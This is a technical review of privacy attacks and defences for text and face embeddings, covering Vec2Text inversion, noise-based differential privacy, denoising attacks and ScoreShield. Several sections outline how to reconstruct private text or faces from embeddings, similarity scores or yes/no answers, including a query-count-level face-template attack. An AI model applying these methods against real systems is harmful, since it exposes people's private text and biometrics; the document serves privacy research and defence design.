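Embedding inversion means reconstructing an input from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, the best-known method for text. It assumes an attacker who holds a stolen embedding and can run any text through the same encoder. The attacker first trains a language model on millions of text and embedding pairs to guess a text from its embedding. The first guess is usually rough, so the attacker embeds it and trains a second model, the corrector, to improve it. The corrector takes the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds and keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

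Vec2Text's corrections greatly improve its first guess. On passages of 32 tokens (words or word pieces), the first guess had a BLEU score of 32. BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences, and 100 is a perfect match. One correction raised the score to 51, and 50 rounds with a wider search raised it to 97 and recovered 92% of the passages exactly. On short clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered 89% of patients' full names. Longer texts are harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder and passages averaging 81 tokens, Vec2Text recovered only 8% exactly, though it still got most of the words. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and this sensitivity to length, and found that Vec2Text could also recover some hard passwords.

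Morris and colleagues tried Gaussian noise as a defence, with encouraging results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate reduced retrieval quality by about 2% and cut the BLEU score of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original value.

### Deleted records that stay on disk

Chakraborttii and colleagues studied vector databases, which store embeddings and find the ones nearest to a query. When a user deletes a record, many of these databases only mark it as deleted, because removing it would damage the graph of links that makes search fast. In ChromaDB, all 500 "deleted" embeddings were still in the index file, essentially unchanged. Anyone who can copy that file can run Vec2Text on them.

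The attack recovered 25.5% of person names and 46.4% of places from 98 biographies of living people. Overall, the recovered text matched the originals only modestly, with a ROUGE-L of 0.207 on Wikipedia articles. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and 1 is a perfect match. The articles were 512 characters long, far more than the 32 tokens used to train this version of Vec2Text. This difference probably explains much of the gap from the earlier results.

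A database could try to prevent this by adding noise to each embedding when storing it. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this on 500 embeddings of 768 coordinates, scaled to length 1. They set $\delta=10^{-5}$, assumed a sensitivity of 1 and used the classical Gaussian formula. Recall@10 is the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that a search still finds. The last column is a prediction from the formula derived below.

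| Stated epsilon | Noise per coordinate | Recall@10 | ROUGE-L | Reported cosine with original | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 100% | 0.207 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 55.8% | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.097 | 26.6% | 0.076 | 0.850 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.242 | 4.8% | 0.075 | 0.550 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.4% | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 4.839 | 0.0% | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

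ROUGE-L stays at 0.073 even when the cosine is 0.000, so about 0.073 is what fluent but unrelated English scores by chance. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore seem wrong to read the ROUGE-L column as a sign that noise suppresses recovery without eliminating it. Relative to that baseline, the noise at a stated epsilon of 100 had already removed over 90% of what the attack recovered. The real problem is that it had also removed nearly half of the correct search results.

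### Why small errors add up

Let $x$ be an embedding of length 1 and $n$ a noise vector with $d$ independent coordinates of standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared length of the noise is close to $d\sigma^2$, because every coordinate contributes about $\sigma^2$. The noise is also nearly at right angles to $x$, as random directions in high dimensions usually are, so the noisy vector has a length of about $\sqrt{1+d\sigma^2}$ and only about 1 of that lies along $x$. The expected cosine between the noisy and the original embedding is therefore

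$$\cos(x+n,\,x)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d\sigma^2}} .$$

With $d=768$, the noise is as long as the embedding at $\sigma=0.036$. At $\sigma=0.48$, it is 13 times as long, and the cosine between the original and noisy embeddings falls to about 0.075.

The formula agrees with the reported cosine at $\varepsilon=10$, but not with the three rows above it, where the reported values are far too high for the stated noise. It fits an independent measurement better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.966 after adding noise of 0.01 to 768-coordinate embeddings from the encoder GTE-base, and the formula predicts 0.964. For another encoder, GTR-base, it reports 0.918, which would fit if those embeddings had a length of about 0.64 instead of 1. The three odd values in *Ghost Vectors* are therefore probably errors. *Ghost Vectors* also states that good retrieval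 (a recall of at least 80%) needs a cosine above 0.85 and noise below 0.02. This agrees with the formula, which predicts 0.87 at $\sigma=0.02$, but contradicts the paper's own row for $\varepsilon=50$, where a cosine of 0.850 goes with a recall of 26.6%.

When only one side of a comparison is noisy, the cosine between the noisy embedding and its original overstates the damage to the similarity score. Suppose a user adds noise $n$ to a query $u$ and compares the result with a clean document $v$ by dot product. The score changes by $n\cdot v$, which has variance $\sigma^2\|v\|^2$. Since $v$ has length 1, the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, regardless of the dimension.

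Noise at $\sigma=0.48$ is still too much for search. If a relevant document has a true score of 0.8, an unrelated one has a score of 0, and their embeddings are at right angles, the difference between their scores has an error with a standard deviation of $0.48\sqrt2\approx0.68$. The unrelated document then ranks higher about 12% of the time. In a database with 5,000 such unrelated documents, roughly 600 would rank above the relevant one. At $\sigma=0.02$ an unrelated document practically never ranks higher, and the noise mainly reorders documents whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

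If both sides are noisy, the dimension matters again. With noise $m$ on the document, the score is

$$(u+n)\cdot(v+m)=u\cdot v+u\cdot m+n\cdot v+n\cdot m .$$

This explains the variance of $2\sigma^2+d\sigma^4$ given earlier. The two middle terms contribute $\sigma^2$ each, and the last, a sum of $d$ products of independent noise values, contributes $d\sigma^4$. At $\sigma=0.48$ the error has a standard deviation of about 6.4. Rescaling both noisy vectors to length 1 doesn't help, because it reduces that standard deviation to 0.036 but also reduces a perfect score of 1 to less than 0.006.

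Designers should therefore add noise to only one of the two embeddings being compared, if they can. The other embedding is then unprotected, so whoever computes the score must be allowed to see it. A service that returns only scores could add noise to the scores instead.

### What epsilon the tolerable noise buys

The stated budgets make the noise look more private than it is, for two reasons. They assume a sensitivity of 1, but two embeddings of length 1 can point in opposite directions and differ by 2, so hiding any embedding among all others takes twice the noise. Real text embeddings are rarely opposite, but a designer who wants to use a bound below 2 has to prove or enforce it. The budgets also rely on the classical formula, whose proof doesn't cover epsilon above 1.

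Balle and Wang's exact condition corrects both. With a sensitivity of 2 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, noise of $\sigma=0.48$ gives an epsilon of about 25 rather than 10. Achieving $\varepsilon=10$ needs $\sigma\approx1$, which lowers the expected cosine to 0.036. The correction is far larger at $\sigma=0.02$, the noise level that search can tolerate. With a sensitivity of 1, the classical formula gives $\varepsilon\approx240$, in line with the claim that usable retrieval needs more than 200, but the exact epsilon is about 1,460. With a sensitivity of 2, it is about 5,400. Neither 200 nor 5,400 is a useful guarantee, but the difference shows that a reported epsilon means little when the formula behind it is applied outside its valid range.

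Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude that noise is unsuitable for protecting deleted records, because noise small enough to keep live records searchable is too small to protect them after deletion. They propose encrypting a user's embeddings when the user asks for deletion and then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and left nothing to invert. The method is a sensible way to handle deletion, but it doesn't protect live records or copies made before the deletion.

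### Removing the noise before the attack

Small noise might still be useful without a formal guarantee, as the early result at 0.01 suggested. But Vec2Text was not designed for noisy embeddings, and Wang and colleagues showed how much this matters. Their attacker can query the noisy encoder but never sees a clean embedding. By submitting the same text ten times, the attacker can estimate the noise level $\sigma$ to within about 1%.

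Ordinary Vec2Text works poorly here because it corrects its guess using the difference between two embeddings, and both are now noisy. At $\sigma=0.01$, the noise has a length of about 0.28 in each embedding and 0.39 in their difference. As the guess improves, the meaningful part of the difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrections depend increasingly on noise.

The new attack removes some of the noise before each comparison. Training a denoising network normally requires clean examples, but a statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate avoids this for Gaussian noise. If $h(y)$ is the network's output for a noisy embedding $y$, then the expected squared distance between $h(y)$ and the unseen clean embedding equals the expected value of

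$$\|h(y)-y\|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2 .$$

The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,h$, measures how strongly each output coordinate responds to the matching input coordinate. A network that returns its input unchanged has a divergence of $d$, so the formula gives $d\sigma^2$, the error without denoising. The attacker has every quantity in the formula and can train the network to minimize its value. The attacker then trains Vec2Text on the denoised embeddings and fine-tunes the denoiser and the text generator together.

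Denoising is possible because text embeddings don't fill their 768 dimensions evenly. Around a typical embedding, Wang and colleagues estimated that the others vary in only about 48 dimensions, while Gaussian noise spreads over all of them. Their denoiser exploits this only partly. On GTR-base embeddings it removed 29% of the squared error, but this was enough for the attack:

| GTR-base, 32-token texts | BLEU | Token F1 |
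|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 63 | 87 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings, σ = 0.01 | 19 | 58 |
| Denoising attack, σ = 0.01 | 49 | 77 |
| Denoising attack, σ = 0.02 | 40 | 72 |

Token F1 measures how many of the right words appear, in any order. In the last row, the attack recovered most of the words at a noise level of 0.02, even though it was trained for 0.01. The tests therefore cover the whole range of noise that Chakraborttii and colleagues consider usable for search. The attack did worse on news articles, which are longer, with a token F1 of 33.

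*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) had already reported an attack that still worked at a noise level of 0.01 and weakened only at 0.1, where the embeddings were no longer usable. But when Wang and colleagues tested the attack, it recovered few of the original words, with a token F1 of 15, even though the texts it found had embeddings similar to those of the originals.

A proper DP guarantee would survive the denoiser, because denoising is post-processing. Noise chosen because it defeated a particular attack has no such protection. The same caution applies to storing embeddings at lower precision, which Seputis and colleagues recommend as a simpler defence than noise. In *Ghost Vectors*, embeddings stored as 8-bit integers still gave 93% of the original ROUGE-L.

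### Hiding less

Since full DP destroys the score, researchers have proposed weaker guarantees that promise to hide less. Metric DP is the oldest of these. It lets the protection fade with the distance between two inputs:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon\|x-x'\|}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

At $\varepsilon=10$, replacing a sentence with one whose embedding is 0.05 away changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65, so an observer can hardly tell the two apart. At a distance of 1, the factor can reach 22,000. Metric DP thus hides which of several close paraphrases someone wrote, but it may reveal the topic.

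The weaker definition helps less than it might seem to. Its standard mechanism draws noise with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|z\|}$, which has an average length of $d/\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. For 768 coordinates at $\varepsilon=10$, that is 77, nearly six times the length of the Gaussian noise that ruined search in *Ghost Vectors*. Reducing it to the length of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.02$ requires an epsilon of about 1,400. At that epsilon, an output could be a million times more likely for one embedding than for another only 0.01 away.

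*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARSE, a method meant to concentrate noise on the embedding coordinates that reveal sensitive words. The user lists these words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE takes sentences that contain them, makes copies without them, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets using as few coordinates as possible. This produces a mask with a weight for each coordinate. SPARSE then adds more noise to coordinates with high weights and less to the rest.

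The test used STS12, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive words that Vec2Text recovered, and utility measures how well the scores match the human ratings.

| Epsilon setting | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Utility, uniform noise | Utility, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
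| 20 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| No noise | 60.1 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

At a setting of 10, SPARSE regained about a third of the utility lost to uniform noise and leaked slightly less than uniform noise did. Noise that mainly changes an embedding's direction performed almost exactly like uniform noise. SPARSE's advantage in reducing leakage was larger for some attributes in clinical notes. Recovery of the patient's sex fell from 88% to 43% with uniform noise and to 28% with SPARSE, and recovery of diseases fell from 70% to 23% with uniform noise and to 18% with SPARSE.

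The epsilon values in this table can't be taken literally. Noise with an average length of 77 would leave the noisy embedding with a cosine similarity of about 0.013 to the original, which is far too low for a utility close to 60. The actual noise must have been much smaller than the definition requires, so the settings are useful for comparing methods within these experiments but not for comparison with *Ghost Vectors*.

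Leakage also depends heavily on the attack. At a setting of 5, Vec2Text recovered 4% of the sensitive words from embeddings protected by SPARSE, while a simple three-layer network that only predicts which words are present recovered 18%. Reconstructing fluent text is hard, so a failed reconstruction doesn't mean the individual words are safe.

SPARSE leaves information outside the chosen concept largely exposed. When the protected words were weekdays, it reduced their leakage by 76% but that of unrelated words by only 12%. Tsai and colleagues prove that its guarantee matches that of uniform noise up to a constant factor, but this factor can be so large that the effective epsilon for a coordinate with a mask weight of 0 is up to 1,000 times the stated one. This fits the aim of leaving such coordinates alone, but it makes the stated epsilon almost useless for judging how well SPARSE protects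 information the user forgot to list.

*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) restricts the guarantee by distance in another way. Ball-DP keeps the ordinary definition but applies it only when one record replaces another within a chosen radius $r$. All such replacements get the full $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ protection. The definition does not cover replacements outside the radius, although Gaussian noise still gives them a guarantee that weakens with distance. The sensitivity, and therefore the noise, is proportional to $r$.

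In the experiments, Ball-DP protected the training records behind a simple classifier built on embeddings, with a radius based on the typical distance between records of the same class. At $\varepsilon=2$ and with the median distance as the radius, accuracy on BANKING77, a set of customer questions to a bank, rose from 27% under standard DP to 64%. Accuracy rose from 66% to 74% on the image set CIFAR-10, but only from 85.6% to 86.2% on the news set AG News. Ball-DP does not hide a record's class, and choosing the radius requires either public data or some of the privacy budget.

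To measure the loss of privacy, Margaryan and Gupta simulated an attacker who knows every training record but one and has narrowed that one down to ten candidates. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On IMDb film reviews at $\varepsilon=2$, the attacker succeeded 18% of the time under Ball-DP with the median radius and 15% under standard DP. At $\varepsilon=8$, the rates were 41% and 33%. The loss of privacy is therefore noticeable but small compared with the best accuracy gains.

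These gains don't carry over to a released embedding. A classifier averages over many records, so replacing one changes it only slightly, but replacing a text moves its released embedding by the full distance between the old embedding and the new one. At $\sigma=0.02$, Gaussian noise gives Ball-DP with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$ only within a radius of 0.009. Two embeddings that far apart have a cosine of 0.99996, so the guarantee covers little beyond trivial changes in wording.

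Some designs abandon DP. In *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025), users embed a query with a private local model and then map the result into the database's embedding space. The map comes from non-sensitive texts that both sides have embedded. The approximation reduced Recall@100 by less than 5% in most tests, and standard inversion attacks failed. But the protection depends on the provider not knowing the local model and the map. The argument that there are too many possible maps to guess is weak, because an attacker may need only a rough approximation. *Ghost Vectors* shows the danger with a related defence, a secret rotation of all embeddings. Inversion did no better than chance while the rotation was secret, but recovered completely once the attacker had it.

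### Noise in training protects other people

The methods above add noise to data before it is released or compared. Developers can also add noise while training the encoder, which protects the people whose texts or images it learned from. This does not protect a user who later submits a private query, because the encoder still returns an exact embedding that an attacker can invert.

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a gradient for every example in a batch, which gives the change to the network's weights that would reduce the loss on that example. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a limit $C$, sums them, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$. In ordinary classification, adding an example contributes one new gradient and doesn't change the others, so the sensitivity of the sum is $C$.

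Similarity encoders usually train on a contrastive loss, which breaks this argument. For matching pairs, such as images and their captions, the loss for pair $i$ in a batch of $B$ is

$$L_i=\log\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_{i,j}-s_{i,i}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when an image is much closer to its own caption than to all the others, so the loss for each pair depends on every other pair in the batch. Adding a pair can change all $B$ existing gradients, each by up to $2C$, as well as contributing a new one. The sensitivity bound becomes $(2B+1)C$, or $4{,}097\,C$ for a batch of 2,048. Large batches normally help private training because the useful signal grows while the noise stays the same, but here the noise grows with the batch.

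Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, compare three ways around this. DP-CLIP sums all the gradients before clipping, which limits the sensitivity to $2C$ but also limits the whole batch's signal to $C$. Logit-DP clips the gradients of individual pairwise similarities. This lets the signal accumulate, but each example still interacts with the whole batch, and the method needs more noise than DP-CLIP. Their method, DP-GCL, splits the batch into random groups of about 16 pairs, compares pairs only within a group, and clips each group's gradient separately. Each pair affects only one group, so the sensitivity is $2C$ regardless of the number of groups, and the groups' signals still add up.

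The improvement is large on some tasks. For photographs of pedestrians with written descriptions, DP-GCL at $\varepsilon=1$ placed the right description in the top ten results for 56% of images, compared with 15% to 16% for the older methods and 15.5% for the encoder before any private training. On a fashion dataset the figure was only 12%, up from 3.5%. A drawback of splitting the batch is that each image has fewer wrong captions to learn from, and groups of 4 to 16 worked best. The guarantee covers a single pair, so someone who contributed a hundred photographs gets much weaker protection.

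## Noise on the similarity score itself

Noise on an embedding has to cover hundreds of coordinates, but a similarity score is a single number, so a service can keep its embeddings secret and add noise only to the scores it returns. ScoreShield, which Razeghi and Rahimi published in July 2026, does this. Its noise doesn't grow with the embedding's dimension, but it is still too large. In tests on faces and document search, the scores became useful only at a stated epsilon of around 100, and the true epsilon was two to three times higher. Part of the problem comes from the method, but the rest is unavoidable because a record's similarity score consists entirely of that record's influence, which DP is meant to hide.

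### Exact scores reveal the embedding

Encryption doesn't make exact scores safe to release, as the earlier example with two coordinates showed. If the secret embedding is $f$ and an attacker submits a probe $q_i$, both of length 1, the score is

$$c_i=q_i\cdot f ,$$

which is a linear equation in the $d$ unknown coordinates of $f$, so any $d$ linearly independent probes are enough to solve for it. Scores based on squared distance take one more probe if the length of $f$ is unknown. Subtracting one equation from the others cancels the squared terms and leaves a linear system.

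Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, applied this to face matchers that keep the stored embeddings under homomorphic encryption. After recovering an embedding, they used an image generator to search for a face with nearly the same embedding. (This Rahimi is not the co-author of ScoreShield.)

These attacks assume that the attacker can submit any vector and run the encoder, but other attacks need less. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) explains that well-trained face networks arrange faces in nearly the same geometry, so an attacker can embed the probe photographs with a substitute network and treat the target's scores as if they came from it. Commercial services often return a confidence value instead of a cosine, but attackers can estimate the cosine from it. They can also use fewer than $d$ scores, since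 least squares still gives a close estimate, according to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026). An attacker can also skip the embedding and work directly on the image. In *Darker than Black-Box*, Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021) did this to reconstruct faces from similarity scores alone.

Returning only yes or no slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker first tries different faces until the system wrongly accepts one, which takes about 1,000 attempts if the system accepts 0.1% of pairs that show different people (a false-match rate of 0.1%). From the accepted embedding, the attacker moves in a random direction until the system rejects, then repeatedly halves the gap to find the boundary. The cosine between each boundary point and $f$ equals the threshold, so each point gives one linear equation. With 512 coordinates and 20 halvings for each,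 the whole attack takes about 11,000 queries. Rahimi and colleagues rebuilt faces from yes-or-no answers in this way, and the system accepted them more than 98% of the time. A follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), cut the number of queries by over 80% by using information from a pretrained image model about what real faces look like.

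Scores can also reveal whether a database contains a particular item. If a search service embeds queries and documents in the same way, anyone who submits a passage in the database gets a score of exactly 1. Razeghi and Rahimi cite several such membership inference attacks as a reason for ScoreShield, though they don't measure how well it stops them.

### How ScoreShield adds noise

In ScoreShield, a trusted curator holds $n$ embeddings of length 1. Someone submits a query, which the method treats as public, and the curator computes its cosine with every stored embedding. The result is a vector of $n$ scores. Replacing one record changes only one of these scores, and by at most 2, so the sensitivity is 2 however large the database is. The curator then adds independent Gaussian noise to each score, with standard deviation

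$$\sigma=\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

and clips the results to the range from −1 to 1.

At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.9, roughly five times the width of the scale. Clipping then turns 92% of the scores into −1 or 1. A close match with a true score of 0.8 becomes 1 about 49% of the time, compared with about 46% for an unrelated item with a true score of 0. Balle and Wang's exact calibration would lower the standard deviation to about 7.5, which makes little difference.

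Clipping makes the scores valid and reduces their average squared error, but it doesn't help decide whether two items match. Razeghi and Rahimi prove that the clipped and unclipped scores lead to the same decision for any threshold below 1. The chance of a wrong decision depends on how far the true score lies from the threshold compared with the noise. If a pair scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.4, noise of 0.13 flips the decision about 1% of the time, and noise of 0.25 flips it about 12% of the time.

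### Faces

The table shows the results at $\delta=10^{-4}$ for one of the two face networks that Razeghi and Rahimi tested. The other gave similar results. LFW is a standard set of photograph pairs on which guessing would score 50%. IJB-B is a harder set, and its columns give the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts (the true-match rate) at a fixed false-match rate. The values in the second column come from applying Balle and Wang's exact condition to the noise actually added.

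| Stated epsilon | Exact epsilon | Noise | LFW accuracy | IJB-B, 0.01% false matches | IJB-B, 0.0001% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| 100 | 335 | 0.09 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| 70 | 181 | 0.13 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 53.8 |
| 35 | 59 | 0.25 | 71.5 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.45 | 61.7 | 0 | 0 |

The stated and exact values differ because the noise formula, like the classical one, fails when epsilon is large. Razeghi and Rahimi present the formula as valid for every epsilon, but at this delta it is safe only up to an epsilon of just under 9. It therefore understates the privacy loss in every noisy row of the table.

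The zeros are partly due to clipping. To keep false matches to one in a million, the threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the score of a typical pair of strangers, which is close to 0. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is about 1.2, but no clipped score can exceed 1. An operator with access to the unclipped scores could use that threshold, but a genuine pair with a true score of 0.7 would then pass only about 2% of the time.

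Razeghi and Rahimi are too generous in placing the practical turning point near a stated epsilon of 70, above which they report performance close to the original. Their examples of good performance at 70 use a delta of 0.4, which would allow a mechanism to publish any given record outright with a probability of 40%. They say they use deltas this large only to show the effect of the noise. At $\delta=10^{-4}$, the noise raises the error rate on LFW from 0.3% to 8% even at a stated epsilon of 100. An 8% error rate might be acceptable for sorting a photo collection, but not for controlling access to a building.

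Some of the noise is unnecessary. Face embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, and the lowest cosines that Razeghi and Rahimi found were around −0.45. They therefore also tried a sensitivity of 1.5, which assumes that no score falls below −0.5. With this assumption, exact calibration and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a fairly loose false-match rate of 1% was unattainable at $\varepsilon=20$ but attainable at $\varepsilon=30$. The assumption doesn't support a formal guarantee unless the curator enforces it, which is easy to do by raising any lower score to −0.5 before adding the noise. For face matching, the curator could raise all negative scores to 0, which halves the sensitivity from 2 to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy, since a negative score never indicates a match.

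All these figures are for a single query. At the noise level of 0.09, an attacker who submitted 10,000 different probes could use least squares to estimate a 512-coordinate embedding with a cosine of about 0.91 to the original. The noise level with the best results in the table therefore only delays this linear-algebra attack. To keep the same guarantee over 100 queries, the curator would have to add ten times as much noise to each score.

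### Document search

The second test used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and a language model answers a question from them. The questions came from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions often require information from several Wikipedia articles. The search returned up to 50 of 22,880 passages. These are the percentages of questions that Gemma 4 26B, a model from Google, answered correctly:

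| Scores used for the search | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No search at all | 26.1 |
| Exact scores | 62.3 |
| Stated epsilon 1, delta 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 |
| Stated epsilon 10, delta 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 |
| Stated epsilon 100, delta 10⁻⁶ | 36.0 |
| Stated epsilon 100, delta 0.01 | 50.2 |

At a stated epsilon of 1 or 10, searching was much worse than not searching, because irrelevant passages misled the model. At an epsilon of 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.08. If an unrelated passage typically has a true score of 0.2, clipping the noisy scores leaves more than 5,000 passages tied at exactly 1. The search breaks ties by position in the index, so nearly all the passages it returns come from the first 220 or so, whatever the question was. Ranking the unclipped scores would hardly help, because a passage with a true score 0.5 above all the others would reach the top 50 only about 1% of the time.

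The search recovered about a quarter of the benefit of exact scores at a stated epsilon of 100, but the exact epsilon for this noise is about 260. The last row looks better, but its delta is over 200 times $1/n$ for this database, when it should be far below $1/n$.

Gemma 3 12B, an older model, was less easily misled but showed the same pattern. It answered 46% of questions correctly without search, 55% with exact scores, 39% at a stated epsilon of 1, and 52% at a stated epsilon of 100, though the last figure used a delta of 0.001. Only one displayed result at a stated epsilon of 10 or less beat the no-search baseline. The margin was 0.6 points, and two runs of an unchanged baseline differed by almost as much.

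The guarantee covers only the scores and anything computed from them alone, such as a ranking. It does not cover the retrieved text that is passed to the language model. Passing on that text revealed nothing private in this experiment because Wikipedia is public, but a hospital that searched patient notes this way would disclose the retrieved notes to the model.

### All pairs at once

Some analyses, such as clustering or looking for duplicates, need the similarity of every pair in a collection. The curator can release these scores as an $n\times n$ matrix, but this requires much more noise. Replacing one record changes a whole row and the matching column, which together contain $2(n-1)$ scores outside the diagonal. Each can change by up to 2, so the sensitivity is

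$$\sqrt{2(n-1)\cdot 2^2}=2\sqrt{2(n-1)} .$$

For 2,048 records it is 128.

ScoreShield reduces the damage from noise by using the constraints that scores in a matrix place on each other. If A has a cosine of 0.9 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.9 with C, both angles are about 26 degrees. The angle between A and C can then be at most about 52 degrees, so their cosine can't be −0.9. Adding independent noise to each score usually breaks these constraints and produces a matrix that no set of vectors could have. ScoreShield replaces it with a nearby valid matrix. This step uses only the noisy matrix, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

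Razeghi and Rahimi prove that for fixed privacy parameters, moving to the nearest valid matrix reduces the total squared error from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$. Without this step, there are $n^2$ entries and the noise variance of each grows in proportion to $n$. The improvement sounds large, but order $n^2$ is a low bar. A curator who ignored the data and published a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else would have perfect privacy and a squared error below $n^2$. The bound does fall as epsilon rises, but at a fixed epsilon a larger collection doesn't make the average score any more accurate. (Finding the nearest valid matrix is also slow, so the large experiments used a faster method that finds a valid matrix but not necessarily the nearest one.)

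The experiments covered image matching and clustering, sentence similarity, and film recommendations. In the results shown, the corrected matrices were more useful than the raw noisy ones and approached the performance of the exact matrices as epsilon rose. At very small epsilons, the noise was too large for the correction to recover the original ranking.

These results don't show that the method can protect a record, because the displayed runs set the sensitivity to 2 regardless of the size of the matrix. That setting protects only against a total change of at most 2 over the whole matrix, measured as the square root of the summed squares. Suppose that replacing one of 2,048 pet photographs changes its cosine with each of the others by 0.1. The total change is 6.4, which is outside the guarantee. To protect any replacement at the same epsilon, the curator would need 64 times as much noise.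 With the noise actually used, ScoreShield's formula would give an epsilon of 640 for a result shown at 10.

### The limit for a single match

Better calibration would improve ScoreShield, but no method can make a single match both accurate and strongly private. Suppose a system compares a query photograph with one enrolled person and answers yes or no. Let $D$ be a database in which the enrolled person is the one in the query, and let $D'$ be the same database with a stranger enrolled instead. The two differ in one record, so the definition of DP applies directly:

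$$\Pr[\text{yes}\mid D]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{yes}\mid D']+\delta .$$

The left side is the probability of accepting a true match, and the probability on the right is that of accepting a false one. Averaging over many people and queries gives

$$\text{true-match rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-match rate}+\delta .$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ and a false-match rate of 0.1%, a system can accept at most about 0.27% of true matches. To accept 95% of them, it needs $e^{\varepsilon}\ge 950$ if delta is negligible, which means an epsilon of at least 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in the false-match rate adds 2.3 to the required epsilon, so a rate of one in a million requires 13.8. The inequality doesn't depend on the embeddings, the network or the type of noise, so a better encoder can't lower the required epsilon.

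A system can reach this bound if its exact comparison is always right. It runs the comparison, then answers yes to a random 95% of true matches and a random 0.1% of non-matches. This satisfies DP with an epsilon of 6.9 and a delta of 0. Adding Gaussian noise to the score instead results in a much larger epsilon. If true matches score 0.7 and strangers score 0, the same two rates require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With a sensitivity of 2 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the exact epsilon is then about 150. Raising negative scores to 0 before adding the noise would lower it to about 51. This is still far above 6.9 because a noisy score reveals more than a yes or no, so a service that needs only a decision should randomise the decision.

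An epsilon of 6.9 is still weak protection. An attacker who has someone's photograph and thinks it equally likely that the person or a stranger is enrolled can be 99.9% sure after a single yes. The service is supposed to give its legitimate users this same information, and DP places the same limit on what users and attackers can learn if both see the same answer.

The argument rests on a few assumptions, and each one suggests a way out:

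- **The whole record is protected.** If the system averages 20 photographs of each person and protects only one photograph, replacing it changes the score by at most 0.1. This hides which photographs someone supplied, but not whether they are enrolled. Protecting all of a person's photographs while releasing a separate score for each has the opposite effect. With 16 photographs, the sensitivity rises from 2 to 8.
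- **Any replacement counts.** Metric DP and Ball-DP give full protection only against replacements by similar records, so they allow a system to distinguish the enrolled person from a stranger.
- **The guarantee covers whoever sees the answer.** A phone that unlocks for its owner doesn't need to hide the match from the owner. Encryption can keep the answer from everyone else, and no noise is necessary.
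- **Both rates come from the same queries, and there is only one answer per query.** More answers make things worse, because their budgets add up.

### Statistics over many records

The limit does not apply when the result depends only slightly on each of many records, as with the average age of 10,000 people earlier. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a gallery of 10,000 strangers a face system would wrongly match to a given photograph. Replacing one person changes this share by at most 0.0001, so Laplace noise of scale 0.0001 is enough for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$. With 95% confidence, the published figure is within 0.03 percentage points of the truth. The auditor can therefore easily tell a false-match rate of 1% from one of 2%, even though no useful answer about an individual match is possible at the same epsilon. The same reasoning applies to an average score or a histogram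 of scores.

Using many records doesn't by itself keep the noise small relative to the result. A search for the nearest neighbour or the highest score uses every record, but its result can depend entirely on one of them, and a list of the top ten results depends on only ten. Rare events are hard to measure for a similar reason. A false-match rate of one in a million is a hundred times smaller than the noise in the auditor's figure, so measuring it would take a much larger gallery or many more comparisons, with a limit on how much any one person can affect the total.

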